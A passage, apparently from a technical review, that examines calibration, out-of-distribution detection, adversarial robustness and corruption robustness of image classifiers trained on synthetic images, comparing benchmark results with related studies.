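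| GenRobust | 48.1% | 47.3% | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| RealFake | 60.1% | 61.2% | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| lbGen | 64.7% | 66.0% | 6.4 | 6.1 |

With the same settings and about the same number of images, both networks depended more on context when trained on images from unchanged Stable Diffusion than when trained on photographs, and probably more on the background too. The synthetic ViT-B nearly tied with its baseline on context and had a smaller background gap, but these results may therefore depend on its 16 million training images or on differences between the training recipes. Training on lbGen images gave better results than training on photographs by four to five points on context and by about half a point on the background gap, though the second difference is too small to count for much. Fine-tuning the generator reduced these biases, but the networks remained less accurate on real photographs than those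 trained on photographs, because lbGen's clean accuracy is about the same as that of unchanged Stable Diffusion.

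## Tests of finished models: calibration and recognising unfamiliar images

Tests of shape, background and context record only which label a model chooses. A classifier also gives that label a probability, which serves as its confidence. A user might let software act alone when its confidence is above 90% and pass all other images to a person. This is safe only if answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and if confidence drops when an image shows something outside the model's classes. Synthetic-only models could fail both conditions, because their training never corrects their confidence on real photographs.

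### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be right. To check this, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

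$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of test images, M is the number of bins and B_m is the set of images in bin m. Suppose a model labels 100 images and the researcher uses three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
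| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.15. This number does not show that the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. A low ECE also does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence for every image has an ECE of zero, but its user cannot use that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

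Accuracy also limits how overconfident a classifier can be. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so a weak classifier can be more overconfident than a strong one.

### Results on ImageNet, renditions and hard photographs

Singh and colleagues computed the ECE with 20 bins on three test sets: ordinary ImageNet photographs; ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as cartoons and sketches; and ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that are unusually hard to classify. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by keeping only photographs that a ResNet50 had misclassified.

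In the benchmark, synthetic-only models are mostly well calibrated on ImageNet and, to some extent, on ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet-A. The real-data baselines are also poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, though generally less so. Singh and colleagues add on their project page that synthetic-only models are well calibrated on ImageNet-R compared with their real-data counterparts. All these results appear in a chart of ECE against error rate, without exact values. The follow-up experiments give exact figures for some of the models, but only on ImageNet.

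Those figures do not fit the first observation very well. The synthetic ViT-B has an accuracy of 51% and an ECE of 0.28, so if it is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 79%. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.09 for a ResNet50 and 0.10 for a Swin transformer, both trained on ImageNet photographs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The training recipes differ, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in ECE.

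Singh and colleagues list calibration as one of the measures on which supervised synthetic-only models lag behind their baselines. Their first observation therefore makes more sense if it refers to SynCLR and SynCLIP rather than to all four models. Even the ViT-B need not have a poor ECE, since a version trained on images generated from full captions reached 0.16.

They also call ImageNet the "in-distribution" case, meaning that the training and test images come from the same dataset. This holds for the supervised baselines, but the synthetic ViT-B was trained on generated images, so its ECE of 0.28 already includes the effect of moving to real ones.

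### SynCLIP and its matched counterpart

The evidence for SynCLIP is better because Singh and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained on the same number of web captions with their original images:

| Image-caption pairs | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, generated images | ECE, original images | ECE, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 55% | 47% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 128 million | 60% | 51% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
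| 256 million | 65% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 371 million | 66% | 55% | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The models trained on generated images have a higher ECE at every size, but by at most 0.03, even though their accuracy is 8 to 11 points lower. Calibration improves with the number of pairs for both kinds of image. The model trained on 371 million generated images and the one trained on 64 million original images both have an accuracy of 55%, but the first has an ECE of 0.16 and the second 0.22. SynCLIP is therefore not unusually badly calibrated for its accuracy, although it needed almost six times as many images to reach 55%. Mixing original and generated images lowered the ECE further, to 0.11 at the largest size.

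### What SynCLR's calibration shows

SynCLR's confidence comes from a final layer that Singh and colleagues trained for 90 passes over the labelled ImageNet photographs. The cross-entropy loss penalised every confident mistake on them, and a single layer has relatively little capacity to memorise the photographs.

Good calibration on ImageNet therefore shows that a final layer trained on photographs can produce sensible probabilities from SynCLR's features, but not that a model can learn calibration from generated images. A version of SynCLR with its final layer trained on generated images would test that, but the benchmark does not include one.

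ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are somewhat better tests of the backbone, because the final layer was not fitted on drawings or on photographs selected for difficulty. But fitting that layer on real photographs had already corrected the model's probabilities before these tests.

### Has the generator already seen the test images?

Singh and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from the generator's training data. Diffusion models learned from images on the web, which is also the source of ImageNet's photographs and has plenty of cartoons and sketches. Generated images may therefore cover ImageNet and ImageNet-R, while the odd photographs in ImageNet-A are harder to find online. The researchers attribute the baselines' better calibration on ImageNet-A to noise in real datasets.

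*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* provides some support for the part about ImageNet-R. Fan and colleagues found that models trained on generated images can be more robust than models trained on photographs when the test images are renditions or sketches. This evidence is indirect because they measured how classification loss falls as the training set grows, not confidence.

The explanation works less well for ImageNet itself. The synthetic ViT-B and SynCLIP both learned from Stable Diffusion images, but their ECEs are 0.28 and 0.16. Changing only the prompts from class names to captions also lowered the ViT-B's ECE to 0.16. Calibration evidently depends less on what the generator learned from the web than on which part of it the prompts bring out.

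Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested coverage more directly in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They generated training images for 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025, and measured the share of real ImageNet images that had a generated image nearby in feature space. Images from newer generators were more tightly clustered and left more of the real images uncovered. Classifiers trained on images that newer generators produced from class names were also less accurate on real photographs. A generator trained on web images does not necessarily reproduce their variety, and improvements in generators alone give little reason to assume that synthetic-only models have become better calibrated since the benchmark.

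Full coverage would not guarantee good calibration. The ResNet50 and the Swin transformer mentioned above were trained and tested on photographs from the same dataset, and both were still off by about 9 or 10 points on average. ImageNet-A's photographs also came from the web, but they were selected because a classifier got them wrong, so low accuracy is almost certain, and so is a high ECE for any confident model. That classifier was a ResNet50 trained on photographs. One might therefore expect the selection to put the real-data baselines at a disadvantage, which makes their better calibration notable.

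### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished model without retraining it. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 84% at T = 1 and 63% at T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The engineer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images kept out of training.

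In experiments by Luo and colleagues, adjusting the temperature lowered the ECE of an ordinary ResNet50 from 0.136 to 0.029 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On Tiny ImageNet it changed nothing, because the ECE was already 0.032 and the best temperature was 1.

Temperature scaling would probably remove much of the synthetic ViT-B's calibration error on ordinary ImageNet photographs, if that error is mostly overconfidence. The benchmark does not report results after scaling, so this is a guess. A fair comparison would also scale the baselines, whose ECE would probably fall too. The direction of the error may vary by task. In the medical study *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), synthetic-only models came closer to ideal calibration than real-data models on two tasks but tended to overestimate risk on others.

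Scaling is less likely to help on ImageNet-A. A temperature chosen on ordinary photographs applies equally to easy and hard ones, and Luo and colleagues note that such corrections, made after training, are sensitive to changes in the kind of image. *SCALE* (2026), a study of tissue images, found the same problem within a single dataset. On the images that human annotators disagreed about most, temperature scaling lowered the ECE, averaged over eight large pretrained models, only from 0.191 to 0.175. Across all images, the average ECE was just 0.035 before scaling, so the poor calibration on the hard images was barely visible in the overall figure.

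For a synthetic-only model, the main difficulty is choosing the held-out images. If they come from the same generator as the training images, the model will probably classify them well and its high confidence will look justified. The temperature fitted to them will then be near 1, and the model will remain overconfident on photographs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) deliberately constructed a classifier to fail in this way, with an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Among networks trained in the ordinary way, errors on generated and real images rose and fell together. Generated images are therefore of some use for comparing models, but the temperature has to match the model's confidence to its actual accuracy on photographs, which requires labelled photographs.

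A few hundred real images would probably be enough to adjust the model's confidence, since there is only one number to fit. Collecting them takes little work compared with photographing a whole training set. A model adjusted this way is still trained only on generated images, but its confidence, like SynCLR's, depends on real ones.

### Generated blends with uncertain labels

Another approach is to change the training labels. An ordinary label expresses no uncertainty, so even a blurry animal labelled "cat" counts as 100% cat. Generated images usually have the same kind of label. Luo and colleagues argue that such labels give a network no examples where uncertainty is justified, and they used a diffusion model to create such examples.

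Their method, calibration-aware semantic mixing, produces pictures that are partly one class and partly another. The generator creates several images from the same grid of noise, each conditioned on a different mixture of the two classes. The shared noise keeps the layout similar while the subject gradually changes, for example from a cat into a dog. An older technique called mixup also blends images and labels, but it averages the pixels of two photographs, which produces an unrealistic, see-through overlap.

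The mixture given to the generator is not a reliable label. A picture made with a 60% share of "cat" may look entirely like a cat, because the change from one animal to the other can be abrupt. Luo and colleagues therefore relabel each picture using CLIP's image encoder E. They compute a typical feature vector P for each class and measure how far along the line between the two classes the picture x lies:

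$$\lambda_E = \frac{(E(x) - P_j)\cdot(P_i - P_j)}{\lVert P_i - P_j \rVert^2}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-s(\lambda_E - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr)}$$

The label gives class i a share of λ and class j the rest. A picture halfway between the classes has λ_E = 0.5, and its label is split evenly. With s = 4, the setting for two of the datasets, a picture at the typical position of class i has λ_E = 1, and its label gives class i a share of 88%, so even this label is not fully certain.

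They add these pictures to the ordinary photographs and train on the blends with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Some blends look so alike that a network can hardly distinguish them, even though their labels differ. According to their analysis, cross-entropy then pulls the network towards the more certain label, while squared error fits both labels equally well.

For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, they found:

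| Training images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.136 | 0.029 |
| Photographs and generated images with ordinary labels | 0.108 | 0.025 |
| Photographs and blends, without relabelling | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Photographs and relabelled blends | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Generated images with ordinary labels raised accuracy slightly but did little for calibration. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the uncertain labels. The full method reduced the ECE of a ResNet50 on ImageNet from 0.091 to 0.013.

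All these networks also trained on photographs, and the method uses real images to compute the typical feature vectors, so the results do not show that blends would fix a synthetic-only model. They do suggest one cause of such a model's overconfidence that is unrelated to how realistic its training images are. Computing the feature vectors from generated images seems feasible, but a synthetic-only version would still need testing on photographs, since blends can only train a model to be uncertain between classes, not about an unfamiliar kind of picture.

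### Prediction sets from a few real images

Conformal prediction is useful when a user needs a guarantee more than an exact probability. It returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated, but the sets are large when the classifier is poor.

The method needs m labelled images that the model has not trained on. For each one, it computes a score for how badly the true label fits the model's output, such as one minus the probability the model gave that label. For the set to include the correct label with probability 1 − α, the method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, as a threshold. The set for a new image includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the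 same source as the m images, so generated images cannot simply replace photographs.

With fewer than 19 photographs, the sets are useless at 95% coverage because they have to include every label, which on ImageNet means all 1,000. For m = 15, for example, the position is 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, which rounds up to 16, but there are only 15 scores.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images to refine the threshold and a few real images to keep it within limits. The method computes scores for many labelled images from Stable Diffusion or FLUX, another image generator, and finds the threshold those scores would give. It then selects two of the real images' scores as lower and upper limits. If the threshold falls between the limits, the method uses it. Otherwise, it uses the nearer limit. The limits' positions among the real scores depend only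 on the numbers of real and generated images and on two settings that the user chooses.

Coverage stays close to the target if real and generated images produce similar scores, and otherwise still meets a guaranteed minimum, which the user can set at 80%, for example. The minimum holds whatever the quality of the generated images, but simply pooling the real and generated scores would remove this guarantee. In experiments that included ImageNet classification, the method gave more informative predictions than ordinary conformal prediction with as few as 15 real images.

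This suits a synthetic-only model because its developer can generate any number of labelled images but may have only a handful of photographs. However, it doesn't correct the model's own probabilities. The guarantee also covers only images like the 15 photographs, not drawings or objects outside the list of classes.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

A classifier for ImageNet always picks one of its 1,000 classes, even for a picture that shows none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting such pictures. Singh and colleagues used the simplest method, which accepts an image as familiar if the model's highest class probability reaches a threshold τ and rejects it otherwise:

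$$\max_k p_k \geq \tau$$

The familiar images were ImageNet photographs. The unfamiliar ones came from SUN397 and Places365, which contain scenes, and from iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals.

Two scores measure how well a model detects unfamiliar images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the confidence threshold τ lets through 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. Both scores depend only on whether familiar images rank above unfamiliar ones, not on whether the probabilities are accurate. A model can therefore be well calibrated on ImageNet and still be bad at detection.

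Averaged over the three sets, the results were:

| Model | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ResNet50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| ResNet50 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Synthetic ViT-B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| ViT-B | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeiT-III | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Swin-B | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| SynCLR | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MAE | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| SynCLIP | 0.72 | 0.76 |
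| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Both supervised synthetic-only models are clearly worse than every supervised baseline at recognising unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs, the synthetic ResNet50 also accepts 86% of unfamiliar images. The real-data ResNet50 accepts 60%, which is better but still far too many to be safe.

Low accuracy probably explains part of this. A model that misclassifies many ImageNet photographs often has low confidence in them, which makes them harder to separate from unfamiliar images. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt, the most accurate model in the benchmark, has the lowest AUROC of the supervised baselines, at 0.80. For the synthetic-only models, even the ImageNet photographs differ in kind from the training images, which were all generated.

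SynCLR does about as well as MoCo v3 on AUROC and somewhat better on FPR@95, but DINOv2 is ahead of both. SynCLR's final layer again matters, because it had already been fitted on ImageNet photographs, the familiar images in this test. The unfamiliar images may not have been entirely new to SynCLR's backbone either. Its 600 million training images came from a long list of WordNet and Wikipedia concepts, which probably included many of the scenes and species in the three test sets, whereas MoCo v3 learned only from ImageNet.

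Whether SynCLIP or CLIP detects unfamiliar images better depends on the score and the test set. CLIP has the higher average AUROC, but SynCLIP has the lower average FPR@95. On iNaturalist, SynCLIP also leads on AUROC, by 0.74 to 0.68, while CLIP leads by 0.08 or 0.09 on the two sets of scenes. In the follow-up experiments with equally large training sets, the models trained on generated images had a lower FPR@95 on SUN397 at all four sizes, for example 0.86 against 0.92 with 64 million pairs and 0.75 against 0.82 with 371 million. Singh and colleagues describe detection inconsistently. They call SynCLR and SynCLIP comparable to their baselines, which fits the numbers better than their conclusion, where they name detection as one of two exceptions to the models' generally tolerable performance.

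Blended training images might help models detect unfamiliar images as well as improve calibration, but the evidence is mixed. For detection, Luo and colleagues measured how spread out the model's probabilities were instead of using the highest one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, their method reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for temperature scaling. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar one, it reached 0.80, about the same as temperature scaling and slightly below mixup's 0.82.

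## Tests of finished models: adversarial perturbations and image corruptions

A classifier can also fail on a picture of a class it knows, because something has altered the pixels. An attacker may have computed a change that misleads the model, or snow, a moving camera or heavy compression may have degraded the photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two cases by what a test measures. For a classifier f, an image x with label y, a set C of kinds of damage and a limit b on the size of a change δ, the definitions are

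$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\bigl[P(f(c(x)) = y)\bigr], \qquad \text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on images damaged in ways that do not depend on the model. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy after each image is given the small change that harms that particular model most. In the 2024 benchmark, all four models trained only on synthetic images did worse than their closest baselines on both measures.

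### How the attacks work

During training, a computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker with full access to the model can do the same calculation for the image. The result, the gradient, gives the direction and rate at which each colour value affects the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

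$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

J is the loss, θ is the set of model weights and ε is the largest change allowed. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Singh and colleagues print the formula without the sign function, which would make the attack much weaker because the gradient for a single pixel is usually tiny. The large drops in accuracy they measured suggest they ran the standard version.

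They set ε to 1/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each value change by at most one step, which a person would not notice.

Such a small change can matter because an image contains so many values. Goodfellow and colleagues start with a single unit that multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products. A change η to the inputs shifts the sum by w·η. If each input can change by at most ε, the shift is largest when η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average size m, that shift is εmn. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 1/255 the sum shifts by about 590m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the sum by only 1.5m if the weights are all about equally large. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes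 to add up in the same way.

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it can miss a more damaging change that takes several steps to reach. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), later work showed that it underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability. Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient before each one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule as

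$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Bigl(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here t is the step number and α is the step size. If a step moves a value outside the permitted range, the projection Π sets it to the nearest edge of that range. For example, if a colour value starts at 100 and can change by at most 1, the projection changes 101.4 to 101.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. In one experiment, Madry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points for each image. The runs consistently ended at similarly high losses, so the researchers concluded that PGD is nearly as strong as any gradient-based attack can be. Singh and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps.

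### Accuracy under attack

Relative robustness is again accuracy on the altered images divided by clean accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, FGSM | Relative robustness, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Relative robustness, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ResNet50 | 2.12% | 4.95% | 1.27% | 2.96% |
| ResNet50 | 26.95% | 33.64% | 16.71% | 20.85% |
| Synthetic ViT-B | 8.84% | 17.35% | 5.06% | 9.92% |
| ViT-B | 27.39% | 35.67% | 20.45% | 26.64% |
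| DeiT-III | 53.22% | 62.92% | 35.51% | 41.98% |
| Swin-B | 48.59% | 58.49% | 23.71% | 28.54% |
| ConvNeXt | 42.19% | 49.33% | 17.51% | 20.47% |
| SynCLR | 7.31% | 9.08% | 6.18% | 7.68% |
| MoCo v3 | 13.21% | 17.23% | 9.11% | 11.88% |
| MAE | 0.67% | 0.99% | 1.34% | 1.98% |
| DINOv2 | 19.10% | 22.61% | 18.71% | 22.14% |
| SynCLIP | 2.40% | 4.35% | 2.02% | 3.67% |
| CLIP | 8.75% | 12.82% | 6.31% | 9.24% |

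Under FGSM, each synthetic-only model keeps at most about half the share of clean accuracy that its closest baseline keeps. The synthetic ResNet50 does worst relative to its baseline, keeping 5% of its clean accuracy while the real-data ResNet50 keeps 34%. Singh and colleagues call SynCLR "loosely comparable" to the other self-supervised models, but this overstates its robustness, since it beats only MAE and keeps less than half the share of clean accuracy that DINOv2 does.

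MAE has the lowest relative robustness of all 13 models, although it was trained on photographs. It has the same architecture as MoCo v3 and was trained on the same 1.2 million images, but under FGSM it keeps only 1% of its accuracy, while MoCo v3 keeps 17%. The main difference between them is the training task.

The synthetic ViT-B keeps a larger share of its accuracy than CLIP under both attacks, and about the same share as MoCo v3 under FGSM. Only comparisons between models trained in similar ways show the effect of generated images.

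MAE's accuracy is also slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM, which suggests that PGD's 20 steps did not always find the most damaging change. Both figures are so close to zero that the difference hardly matters for the ranking.

### Noise, blur, weather and compression

Researchers usually test robustness to common corruptions with ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. One extra corruption in each group brings the total to 19. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test should measure how well a model classifies images with corruptions that were not in its training data.

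Singh and colleagues used five of the 19 corruptions: shot noise (grain caused by the discrete nature of light), motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The corruptions in ImageNet-C don't take into account how far away things are. Its motion blur, for example, blurs the whole picture equally, whereas a moving camera blurs nearby objects more than distant ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed corruptions that depend on depth. They used a separate network, MiDaS, to estimate the distance to each part of the scene, because ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements. The resulting test set is called ImageNet-3DCC.

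Singh and colleagues took five corruptions from it as well. Near focus keeps the closest part of the scene sharp and blurs the rest, and far focus does the opposite. For the two kinds of motion blur, a program turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it and combines the views. The camera moves mainly across the scene in XY motion blur and towards or away from it in Z motion blur. The fifth is fog, which follows the standard optical formula:

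$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

R is the original colour at pixel x, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance and β sets the thickness. If half of an object's own colour gets through at 10 metres, only a quarter gets through at 20 metres.

Kar and colleagues adjusted the strength of their corruptions to match the older set. Where both sets contain a similar corruption, such as motion blur, they chose each strength level so that the corrupted images were, on average, as similar to the originals as those in the older set.

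### Results by family

The benchmark averages all ten corruptions. Splitting them by test set gives a clearer picture. The last three columns show the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps:

| Model | Average accuracy, all ten | Share kept, all ten | Share kept, ImageNet-C | Share kept, ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ResNet50 | 14.37% | 33.50% | 15% | 52% |
| ResNet50 | 52.96% | 66.10% | 60% | 72% |
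| Synthetic ViT-B | 25.37% | 49.78% | 42% | 57% |
| ViT-B | 53.55% | 69.74% | 65% | 74% |
| DeiT-III | 70.89% | 83.80% | 84% | 84% |
| Swin-B | 61.65% | 74.21% | 72% | 76% |
| ConvNeXt | 68.76% | 80.40% | 79% | 82% |
| SynCLR | 49.88% | 61.99% | 50% | 74% |
| MoCo v3 | 54.28% | 70.81% | 66% | 76% |
| MAE | 34.50% | 51.04% | 43% | 59% |
| DINOv2 | 70.89% | 83.90% | 82% | 86% |
| SynCLIP | 23.50% | 42.64% | 31% | 54% |
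| CLIP | 45.61% | 66.81% | 59% | 74% |

All four synthetic-only models are further behind their closest baselines on ImageNet-C than on the depth-aware set. The synthetic ResNet50 trails by 45 points on ImageNet-C and 20 on the depth-aware set, and SynCLIP by 28 and 20. SynCLR is 16 points behind MoCo v3 on ImageNet-C but only two behind on the depth-aware set, where its raw accuracy is higher, at 59.4% against 58.1%. Its gap in the overall average therefore comes almost entirely from ImageNet-C.

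Part of this contrast may reflect severity, since most baselines also lose more on ImageNet-C. The individual corruptions show that SynCLR nevertheless has a particular problem with that set:

| Corruption | Share kept, MoCo v3 | Share kept, SynCLR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 74.5% | 53.7% | 20.8 |
| Motion blur | 63.5% | 46.6% | 16.9 |
| Snow | 60.4% | 50.2% | 10.2 |
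| Pixelation | 63.2% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| JPEG compression | 67.3% | 49.3% | 18.0 |
| Near focus | 85.0% | 84.0% | 1.0 |
| Far focus | 80.6% | 79.4% | 1.2 |
| Fog with depth | 76.5% | 75.2% | 1.3 |
| XY motion blur | 71.0% | 68.1% | 2.9 |
| Z motion blur | 66.1% | 62.3% | 3.8 |

SynCLR is 17 points behind MoCo v3 on ImageNet-C's motion blur but only three behind on XY motion blur, although both tests imitate camera movement and do similar damage to the image. These results don't fit the otherwise natural conclusion that SynCLR copes with blur and fog but not with noise and compression.

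Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a blurred image also contains some compression damage. SynCLR is weak on JPEG compression, and this could lower its scores throughout the set. That is only a guess, because the benchmark does not test blur and compression separately.

Singh and colleagues attribute the overall gap to the training images. They argue that real photographs already contain some noise, blur and compression, while generated images currently lack them.

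### How much of the gap is low accuracy?

Most synthetic-only models are also less accurate on clean images, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A weak model may classify many images correctly by only a small margin, so slight damage can change its answer. Or it may recognise only the easiest images, which should remain recognisable after more damage. Dividing accuracy on damaged images by accuracy on clean images does not correct for either effect.

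The synthetic ResNet50, like the synthetic ViT-B, loses about as many percentage points to the ten corruptions as its baseline, so its gap shows mainly in the ratio. SynCLR and SynCLIP show a gap on both measures. SynCLR loses 30.6 points, compared with 22.4 for MoCo v3, and SynCLIP loses 31.6, compared with 22.7 for CLIP.

Another correction, effective robustness, can be very misleading for weak models. It usually means a model's accuracy on altered images minus the accuracy predicted from its score on clean images. Hritik Bansal and Aditya Grover report it in *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) for ImageNet classifiers trained on real images, generated images or both. The classifiers trained only on generated images failed on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with 3.3% accuracy, yet their effective robustness was 25.5%. On the usual definition, their predicted accuracy would have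 been minus 22%, which is impossible, so the trend used to predict it evidently does not extend to models this weak.

SynCLR provides better evidence that low accuracy is not the whole explanation. It is more accurate than MoCo v3 on clean photographs (80.46% versus 76.66%) but less accurate under both attacks and on average across the ten corruptions. The two models also differ in training method and number of images, so the comparison cannot show that the generated images caused SynCLR's lower robustness.

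The image-text models that Fan and colleagues trained on identical captions allow a more controlled comparison. The model trained on 371 million generated images is as accurate on clean photographs as the one trained on 64 million original images, so low clean accuracy cannot explain a difference in robustness. The model trained on generated images is still more fragile, despite its much larger training set. It keeps 31% of its accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions and 4% under FGSM, compared with 44% and 9% for the model trained on original images.

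A model trained on 371 million generated images keeps 31% of its accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 52% for a model trained on the same number of original photographs. This 21-point gap is about three-quarters of the 28-point gap between SynCLIP and the benchmark's CLIP model. The rest may come from differences in the training recipe or in the photographs.

The supervised models lack a matched comparison of this kind, and their results depend heavily on the training recipe. DeiT-III and ViT-B are both vision transformers trained on photographs, but DeiT-III keeps 63% of its accuracy under FGSM and ViT-B keeps 36%. That difference is larger than the difference between ViT-B and the synthetic ViT-B. On the ten corruptions, DeiT-III's 14-point lead over ViT-B is smaller than ViT-B's 20-point lead over the synthetic ViT-B.

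The shuffled-square test by Burgert and colleagues showed that the training recipe matters for ResNet50s too, and the benchmark's real-data ResNet50 was probably trained with a modern recipe. The supervised synthetic-only models are clearly fragile, but it is uncertain how much of their gap with real-data models comes from the generated images.

### Does shape bias protect against corruption?

Singh and colleagues' results do not fit the claim from earlier research, cited in introducing their shape-bias test, that networks relying more on shape are more robust to common corruptions. SynCLIP has the highest shape bias of the 13 models but the second-lowest relative robustness to corruptions. The synthetic ViT-B has a higher shape bias than any of the supervised baselines but is less robust than all of them. Of the image-text models trained with the same 371 million captions, the one trained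 on generated images has the higher shape bias but is far less robust.

The claim comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018 preprint, published in 2019), which introduced the cue-conflict test. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaced the original textures but left most shapes recognisable. Training a ResNet50 on the repainted images instead of the photographs raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also withstood almost every distortion tested better than the one trained on photographs, even though it had never trained on those distortions. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges.

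Training on both photographs and repainted images improved results on 13 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. It lowered the overall corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. Geirhos and colleagues explained that noise, rain and snow easily distort textures, while an object's shape stays relatively stable.

But repainting both makes texture useless as a clue and makes the training images more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects with edge maps, black-and-white drawings of an image's outlines. Edge maps remove texture without adding any variety of style.

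They trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes. Most versions learned first from altered images and then from a mixture of altered images and photographs, and all reached about 87% on clean photographs. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias that follows from them and the average accuracy on 15 corruptions:

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
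|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
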